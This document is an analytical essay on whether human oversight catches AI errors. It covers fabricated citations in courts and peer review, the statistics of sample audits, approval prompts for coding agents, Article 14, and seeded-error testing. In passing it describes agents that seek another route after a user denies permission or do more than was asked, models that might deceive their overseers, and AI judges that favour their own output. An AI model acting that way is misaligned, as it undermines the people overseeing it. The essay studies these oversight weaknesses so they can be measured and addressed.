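Invented references have also passed peer review by experts in AI. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 (1%) of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. At another conference, ICLR, some submissions with invented references had received scores of 8 out of 10.

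The NeurIPS count builds on work by GPTZero, which benefits when people worry about undetected AI text. But researchers with no detector to sell have found the same problem at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. More than 100 were in that conference's main programme or its companion volume, Findings, so the problem extended beyond small workshops.

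These reviewers' failure is less surprising given that conferences ask them to judge whether a paper's methods and results are sound. They may read the reference list only to see whether important work is missing. Looking up one citation takes a minute, but looking up all of them takes much longer. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it. If four reviewers each do this independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 41%.

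Most affected papers seem to contain only a few invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly preprints, which researchers post online before journal review. In the arXiv preprint archive, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points after language models came into wide use. The share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who looks only for obviously fake papers would therefore miss most of the affected ones.

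### Why the records give no catch rate

None of these records shows what proportion of fabrications reviewers catch. A case enters Charlotin's database only after several things have happened:

recorded cases = fabrications that reach a reviewer × share the reviewer misses × share that someone later discovers × share that a court decision records

Recorded cases of fabrications that passed review don't show what share reviewers catch. Suppose a database lists 100 cases, and half of all missed fabrications are eventually discovered and recorded. Reviewers must then have missed 200. They caught 20% if 250 fabrications reached them, but 99% if 20,000 did. The total is unknown because fabrications that a lawyer deletes before filing leave no public trace, and neither do those that nobody notices.

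Whether anyone discovers a fabrication also depends on who reads the document. The child's lawyers in *R v J* were looking for mistakes, and Burton Crawford knew which books she had written. An internal memo or a company's market report may never reach anyone with that motive or knowledge, so fabrications in such documents rarely become public. Charlotin concludes from the database that there aren't many cases "all things considered". He may be right, but confirming it would require estimates of how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many fabrications went unnoticed.

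Zhao, Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by checking whole archives instead of collecting known cases. They searched for each reference's title in large academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match, for example because of a formatting error, so they used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that by August 2025 invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.27% in a sample of published biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive that covers social science and law. They also estimated that these archives and one other gained about 147,000 invented references during 2025.

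These figures show how common fabrications are in papers that have already passed whatever checks they received. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. Authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% while rewriting a section, without anyone noticing that they were false. The comparison also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps sometimes because of their references. It is good evidence that ordinary journal review leaves most invented references in place, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers detect them.

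Moderation on arXiv let through 78.8% of non-existent references, but moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They stopped some of these references by rejecting manuscripts that were poor in other ways, as rejected manuscripts contained non-existent references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones.

### Is fabrication becoming rarer?

Fewer invented citations seem to be appearing in court. Robert reports that Charlotin's database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

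The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases can take months to reach the database. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the other 254 were probably older decisions that Charlotin learned of later. The figures for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way. If late additions raised the third-quarter figure by 25%, it would reach 470, slightly above the current first-quarter figure.

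Court decisions also lag behind the technology. The false citations in the extradition appeals were before the court by September 2025, but the judgment came the following July. Many decisions from 2026 must therefore concern text from older models. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after the publicity, and judges may now write less often about a familiar problem. Either change would reduce the count even if models invented citations as often as before.

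Research papers show no such fall yet. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the rate still rising when their data ended in August 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which verified suspect references by hand, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Most of the papers in both studies were written before the fall in court cases began, so the results don't contradict it.

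Fabrication rates vary by tool. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite, language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Even specialised legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But a lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer fabrications. If a new model invents references half as often and people ask it for three times as many, the number of invented references still rises by 50%.

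### Real sources with false contents

The errors that remain may be harder to see. A simple search exposes an invented case, but a reviewer has to read the decision to find that a real case is falsely described. Zhao, Wang and colleagues believe that real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

The Deloitte report also contained errors of this kind. It cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist noted in the enquiry that the article argued against restrictive conditions on welfare, although Deloitte had used it to support its own recommendations for the system. The report also treated *Amato*, an important welfare case, as if a court had decided it. A critic quoted in the AI Incident Database pointed out that the case had ended in consent orders (an outcome the parties agree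 on). Searching for *Amato* would have confirmed that the case existed without revealing this error.

Correcting a citation can make its errors harder to detect. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. With no quotations left to search for, a checker would have had to read the decisions to find the errors.

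Similarly, the prosecutor in *R v J* said she had meant to cite a real House of Lords decision from 2009, but the child's lawyers replied that the legal principles in the record could not be found in that decision either. Confirming that the decision existed would not have shown whether it supported those principles.

Some fabricated references can also survive a quick search. One example in *Testing Our Foundations* had the title and venue of a real paper but listed prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked only titles, so their method would have accepted it. Fabricated references do differ slightly from real ones in their wording, though. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten commercial models and trained a simple program to detect their fabricated references from the text of the reference alone. Given one fabricated and one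 real reference, the program would rate the fabricated one as more likely to be fabricated about 88% of the time.

We can't tell from the records how quickly subtle errors are replacing obvious ones. If models stopped inventing cases but misdescribed real ones as often as before, misdescriptions would make up a growing share of known errors without becoming more common. Many misdescriptions would also never reach a database, because proving that a lawyer has misread a decision takes far more work than proving that the decision doesn't exist.

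## What does this mean for oversight that depends on people noticing?

The evidence counts most against schemes that rely on someone spotting a rare harmful item among many sound ones, especially if nobody can undo the harm. Four common schemes depend on people noticing faults: preference ratings in training, sample audits of deployed output, approval steps for AI agents, and legal duties of human oversight. All four still have some use when people miss the faults, but often not for the purpose that justified them.

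### Preference ratings in training

Training a model on human ratings (RLHF) won't teach it to give right answers unless the raters notice which answers are wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators noticed fewer of the model's wrong answers after this training than before it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own preferences. Fifty online workers read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and explained their choice on the next page. In 200 cases, four per participant, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

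This suggests that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that a rater compared the answers carefully. It doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong. The second page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

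Wu also measured how much wrong ratings damage reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, by reversing some of the preferences in their training data. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. Developers could easily overlook the problem, because reversing 10% lowered the standard accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points.

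The damage also depended on which ratings were wrong. Reversing 30% of the preferences nearly destroyed the signal when those were the closest calls, but left it largely intact when they were the clearest. Raters are probably wrong most often on close calls, so tests that use random errors may understate the damage. But both models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be less affected.

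As with majority votes, collecting more ratings doesn't help if most raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain right one.

Raters who can't spot errors still provide useful information about tone, clarity and length, because for those qualities the developer wants to know what raters prefer. They can also reject answers that are visibly broken. Their ratings are much weaker evidence that an answer to a hard medical or legal question is correct.

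### Sample audits of deployed output

In a sample audit, reviewers inspect some of a system's outputs to estimate how many are faulty overall. If they inspect 300 and flag none, the usual 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 1%. This comes from a shortcut called the rule of three:

upper bound = 3 ÷ number inspected

If 1% of outputs were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones only about 5% of the time. But the rule assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty output they see. If their catch rate is H, and they raise no false alarms,

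upper bound = 3 ÷ (number inspected × H)

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 300 outputs and no flags | Outputs needed, with no flags, for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 39% | About 2.5% | About 770 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |

The 39% is the catch rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. A 10% rate is also possible, since participants fixed one of those defects in only 1 of 12 attempts.

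Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case in which an automated check audited a system that took food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, which by the rule of three would imply that at most 3% of conversations were faulty. But people who read the full transcripts and the record of the system's actions confirmed 23 distinct defects.

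The check had missed them because its developers set it to fail a conversation only if the system stopped responding or broke a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but its notes didn't affect the result. A human audit could fail in the same way if the reviewers' form had no place to record the problems they saw. The case also shows that people can find many faults when they read everything instead of spot-checking.

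Reviewers usually flag some outputs, and some of those flags are false alarms. If p is the true fault rate and F is the false-alarm rate,

flag rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flag rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI systems that grade other AI systems. The auditor needs H and F. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a batch of items with known answers.

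The correction removes the bias in the flag rate but magnifies its sampling error, because it divides by H − F. For Reviewer B, H is 54% and F is 46%, so the error grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5. If 5% of outputs are faulty, B flags 46.4% of them on average, compared with 46% if none are faulty. In a sample of 300, that is a difference of about one flag, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

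The table shows the resulting margin of error for several reviewers. The last row uses the rates of an AI classifier from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The classifier judged whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar and didn't look for faults, but its row shows how little the correction magnifies error when a judge is accurate.

| Judge | H | F | Sampling error multiplied by | 95% margin for 300 outputs, 5% of them faulty |
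|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 70% | 30% | 2.5 | ±13 points |
| Reviewer B | 54% | 46% | 12.5 | ±71 points |
| Kaufman and Murali's programmers | 49% | 26% | 4.3 | ±22 points |
| Comment classifier | 87.1% | 3.2% | 1.2 | ±3.5 points |

An audit by reviewer B can't distinguish a faultless system from one that is usually wrong. Even the better margins are too narrow, because they are calculated as if H and F were known exactly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example in which the correction reduced an apparent 11-point difference between two conditions to 3 points. After allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, the interval ran from −15 to +20 points.

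The correction also assumes that H and F are the same for the audited outputs as for the calibration set. If a new model makes subtler errors, the old catch rate will be too high. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty under both models, but the catch rate falls from 39% to 10%. Ignoring false alarms, the flag rate falls from about 2% to 0.5%, so the new model wrongly appears four times as reliable.

An audit with no flags can be a warning sign, because reviewers with moderate ability can avoid false alarms only by flagging very rarely, which also lowers their catch rate. If reviewer A became reluctant enough to flag just 0.3% of sound outputs, A would catch only about 4.5% of faulty ones. Flagging none of 300 outputs would then be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 17%.

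Audits can still find obvious faults even when reviewers miss subtle ones. They also leave a sample that the organisation can search again once someone discovers a new kind of error. For example, after a journalist asked about invented sources in the Deloitte report, a second review found other mistakes.

### Approval steps for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, which may include running commands, editing files or spending money. Many ask for permission first, but this protects users only if they notice in time that an action is dangerous or goes beyond the task.

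Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of oversight with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

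Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

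People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, but only 5.9% of the actions the task required. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, compared with about 0.6 for Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

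Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the money, data or recipient involved. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary requests. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but clear wording and frequent problems probably both help people notice.

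*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also suggests that the wording of approval requests matters. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever code the script contains.

Asking less often did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment. Some participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from other participants' ratings.

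Developers who carefully check an agent's code don't always check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a significant difference. Code review can't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

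Among the developers surveyed, 69% also agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with their agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands and some other risky actions without reading them, but the survey can't show whether inspecting changes caused this.

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. This rate doesn't prove that they are careless or that they trust the agent. Most requests are probably harmless, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

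When users don't notice a dangerous action, an approval step still records who allowed it. It also lets users tell the agent things it doesn't know. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that through oversight, people contribute their circumstances, preferences and expertise as well as fix errors. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they want.

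However, refusing an action may not stop what the agent is trying to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies permission. They can also do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight gets worse with use. Their summary is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has five steps:

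1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can follow them, while the user is also trying to get a task done.
2. After approving many harmless requests, the user stops paying close attention.
3. The user does less of the work personally, and so loses skill and an understanding of what the agent is doing.
4. The user is therefore least prepared for rare and serious failures, when intervention matters most.
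5. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens scrutiny further.

The link between automation and poor preparation for emergencies is an old idea. Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation in 1983.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention fades during a session. The evidence that users lose skill over months or years is less direct, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from people who wrote essays with chatbots and from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and the experiments described here do not test it.

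The strongest reply is that human oversight can be useful without being perfect. People still catch visible failures, such as a program that crashes. Experts also do better on some tasks, as the advanced programmers did in the coding experiment. Experience may change how people supervise. According to usage records cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

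Even a user who misses most harmful actions may catch an agent that repeats them. If a user has a 13.6% chance of catching each harmful action, and the chances are independent, the user has a 77% chance of catching at least one of ten. At 5% per action, the chance is still 40%. After catching one, the user can correct the agent's instructions and repair the earlier damage.

This reply doesn't help much with an action that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential data to an outsider. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the harm happens 86% of the time. The chances to catch a harmful action may not be independent either, because a user who accepts a command once may also tell the agent not to ask again. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned that option on for shell commands, which can change or delete files, or have bypassed permission requests.

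A weak check can also deter people from careless work, but only if the penalty is large enough:

chance of inspection × catch rate × penalty > gain from carelessness

Suppose a contractor saves $100 by not checking an AI-written report. If auditors inspect 5% of reports and catch 39% of the faults in them, the penalty has to exceed about $5,100 to deter this. A company can respond to the threat of a penalty, but a model's behaviour changes only if its developers use the discovered faults to improve it. Training on those faults alone could leave in place the faults that reviewers miss.

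The argument and the reply mostly concern different failures. Imperfect oversight can control faults that are visible, repeated or reversible. Mitchell and colleagues are most convincing about rare and serious failures, where a user may get only one chance to intervene.

### Article 14 and legal duties of oversight

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to overrule or stop the system.

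These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems in use before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

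Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

A duty to detect anomalies helps little with silent errors, because they look normal. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the model was sometimes wrong but still missed most of its errors. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. These figures give no sign that awareness protects people, though the gap may exist because people who delegate more hear about more problems.

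*Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it would be to legally enforce a duty of awareness. It also argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person independently caught 39% of false matches, and either could block a match, together they would catch 63%. They would catch fewer if the second person relied on the first, as may have happened when a manager confirmed the prosecution decision that cited *R v J*. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

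If the overseer misses an error, Article 14 still provides for someone who can reverse a decision or stop the system when the error is found another way, such as through a rejected applicant's complaint. But holding that person responsible for errors they could not detect would create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, though a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of the share of errors overseers catch when deciding whether oversight is effective.

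### Which schemes the evidence weakens most

The evidence most undermines having people approve individual agent actions when requests are frequent and hard to interpret. People sometimes catch very few mistakes, and some mistakes are irreversible. Yan's results suggest that approval works considerably better when users can see what an action will do, so the problem is partly how requests are designed.

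Audits that report few or no faults are weak evidence of correctness if nobody has measured what share of faults the reviewers catch. They may understate the fault rate tenfold and falsely reassure people who never saw the outputs. Preference ratings are similarly weak evidence of correctness, but they remain useful for learning what people like.

The evidence weakens the case for Article 14 least, because the power to stop or overrule a system is useful no matter who finds the fault. But it counts against treating having a human reviewer as proof that a system is safe.

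## What makes a human check informative again?

A human check becomes much more informative when the reviewer can test the output against something outside it, such as a cited source, a program's behaviour or a known answer. Organisations can also try to improve the inspection itself with more time, expert reviewers or help from another AI model, but the evidence for these remedies is mixed. By planting known errors, organisations can measure how many faults reviewers catch, which they need to know to judge whether any of these changes works.

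### Planting errors among real items

Airports have long used threat image projection to measure their baggage screeners. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if they raised the alarm, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. Managers therefore learn how many threats each screener catches, even though real bombs are extremely rare.

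An organisation could test its reviewers of AI output in the same way. An expert would check a set of outputs thoroughly, then change a dosage, a citation or a line of code in some of them. Reviewers would see both the changed and unchanged outputs in their normal queue and learn after each verdict whether they were right. The share of unchanged outputs they flagged would be the false-alarm rate. The organisation would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it, since a fake citation could otherwise end up in court.

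The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study and Anthropic's paid testers each took a one-off test with planted errors. Both groups caught few of them, but neither experiment tested whether planting errors continually would make people catch more.

Feedback is one reason to expect some improvement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants caught more silent defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions were right, although practice may explain part of the gain.

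The other reason is that planted errors make faults more common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. At the best threshold for faults this rare, reviewer A from the earlier examples catches only one or two. Adding 40 planted errors raises the share of faulty items back to about 5%. If A cares as much about missing a planted error as a real one, A's best threshold returns to the midpoint, and A catches about 7 of the 10 real faults. But A's false alarms also rise, from about 18 to about 300, because A is no better at telling good items from bad.

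Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If the true rate is 39%, a 95% margin of error of ±10 points requires about 90 planted errors, and ±5 points requires about 370. A reviewer who sees one planted error each working day would need more than four months to reach 90, so a small organisation may be able to measure its reviewers only as a group.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this for software in the early 1970s:

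real faults = real faults found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors and 12 real faults, the estimate is 30 real faults, of which 18 are still there.

### Do the planted errors resemble real ones?

Mills's estimate assumes that reviewers catch planted and real faults at the same rate. If reviewers in the example above caught real faults only half as often as planted ones, there would be 60 real faults, and 48 would remain.

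*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of answers with labelled faults, which came about in different ways. Recchia and Mangat also worked on *Confirmation bias*. The table shows how well people did on three of the collections, one of which covers three subjects.

| Material | Origin of the faults | Faulty items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
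| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 44% | 8% |
| Sentences about law | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own mistakes | 82% | 4% |
| Sentences about Lojban | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own mistakes | 87% | 1% |
| Sentences about surgery | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own mistakes | 90% | 9% |
| Python programs | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted on request | 98% | 1% |

Programmers caught nearly all the planted bugs, while a clinician caught fewer than half of GPT-4's own medical mistakes. The faults had different origins, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers chose medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and the programmers had to support their verdicts with test cases. Still, an organisation can't assume that reviewers who catch 98% of planted bugs will catch 98% of other faults.

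Experts can make planted errors harder to spot. For a collection of science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer, and experts revised 165 of the 198 drafts to fool non-experts who could search the internet and use a calculator. The resulting errors are subtle, but they may not be the ones a model makes by itself. The researchers also warn that the planted errors may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive people.

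Faults from an organisation's own past output are probably the most realistic ones to plant. They still make an easier test than the full range of real faults, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed.

A seeded test should also record why the reviewer rejected an item. When programmers judged explanations of whether code worked, they rejected 92% of the wrong ones, but their account of the error matched the reference description only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have arisen because an explanation contained several errors. But a reviewer who rejects an item for a mistaken reason may miss the same fault next time.

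### Testing the output instead of inspecting it

Looking up a citation shows only whether the source exists. Someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim, as with the corrected *Leiske v. Kidd* brief, and the source may itself be wrong.

Running code shows what a program does with the inputs someone tries. The 98% catch rate for Python bugs suggests this can work well when reviewers have to find an input that makes a faulty program fail. But in the coding-agent experiment, most participants ran extra checks, and many of those checks could not have exposed the defect. A program can also pass every test and still do the wrong job if whoever wrote the tests misunderstood what the user wanted.

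Machine-checked proofs cover every case instead of a few examples. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to inspect the steps for errors, but a person still has to check that the formal theorem means what its readers think it means.

A correctly proved theorem may not mean what its author intended, and the difference can be easy to miss. For example, if a Lean user declares two numbers as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a theorem that subtracts them will treat 3 minus 5 as 0, because negative numbers aren't available. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that no object satisfies, in which case the proof is valid but useless.

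Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on an OpenAI model's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Lean can check the reasoning, but not whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists have in mind. A specialist still has to check the definitions, which takes far less reading than checking the whole proof.

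Formal proof works best for mathematics and for software with a precise specification. It offers little help with a legal strategy or a summary of a meeting, because nobody can fully state in advance what would make one correct.

### When the answer key is wrong

Both seeded errors and external tests depend on someone knowing the right answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with an expert's answer. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the AI, whose final score was 49 out of 50.

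As models improve, a mismatch with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 98% of items and the key on 95%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 1,000 items, they will disagree on 69. The model will be right on 49 of these, the key will be right on 19, and both will be wrong on one.

An organiser should therefore investigate disagreements between the model and the answer key before counting them as faults. But this won't reveal errors that the two share. Such errors should be rare when the answers are long numbers that nobody could guess, as in most of Chandra and colleagues' problems. They become more likely if the expert used AI to prepare the key, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge happened in some cases.

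An ambiguous question can also make a sound answer look wrong. After the final runs, the team found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and adjusted the marking to accept the alternatives they had seen. In medicine, the answer key can also be disputed. For 97 of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither of the two clinicians who reviewed the question chose the official answer. The researchers excluded these questions from their results because they couldn't tell who was right.

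### AI critics and debate

An AI critic reads another model's output and points out possible faults, which a person then checks. This can work because confirming a specific objection is often easier than finding it. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. The summaries were fairly simple, however, so the result doesn't show that critics help with difficult expert work.

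In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's reasoning before a judge decides. Supporters hope that refuting a false argument is easier than defending it, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows less than either debater.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of such schemes. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it argued would therefore be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. They instead measure how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

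agent score difference = log(T) − log(L)

T is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the model argues for it, and L is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the model argues for that one. If T is 0.8 and L is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the model, T and L are both 1 and the difference is zero, so the judge's verdict doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones.

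In a small experiment with 100 maths questions, debate gave models a stronger incentive to argue for the truth than any other scheme tested. "Consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model arguing for one side, did worse than letting the judge answer without help. More persuasive debaters increased the advantage of arguing for the truth, but extra rounds made no significant difference.

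The judge was GPT-4o mini, so the experiment doesn't show that debate helps people. The researchers also told the models to argue for false answers, and a model that deceives without being told to might argue differently.

Results with human judges are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, people did not improve significantly more overall when they read a model's arguments for both answers, and participants did worse on average than the model's original answers. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the human testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

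Deferring to the model would therefore have worked about as well or better on average in both cases. But deferring gives no protection against the model's mistakes, and it could lose its average advantage if the model became less reliable or started to deceive its users.

### How far can people rely on an AI judge?

An AI judge's catch rate can depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and passed all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. The second result gives a d′ of about 0.8, slightly better than Kaufman and Murali's programmers achieved.

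The harsher prompt seems mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for rejecting a proposal. The scores imply that experts considered about 74% of the proposals unsound, so rejecting everything would have been right more often than the model, which was right 61% of the time. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and these figures don't show how well current models would do.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports better results. Two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper treats as comparable. This comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because averaging the two experts' scores removes some of their disagreement. A third expert of similar quality should have correlated with that average at about 0.63.

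In August 2026, people were still clearly better than models at judging proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, and each score had a margin of about ±10 points.

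The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the people spent only about 10 minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might have judged better with more resources.

AI judges can also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. A manager who used the same model to do a task and approve the result could accept poor work. But some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement. A model that can't identify why its own answer is wrong might approve the same wrong answer from any other model.

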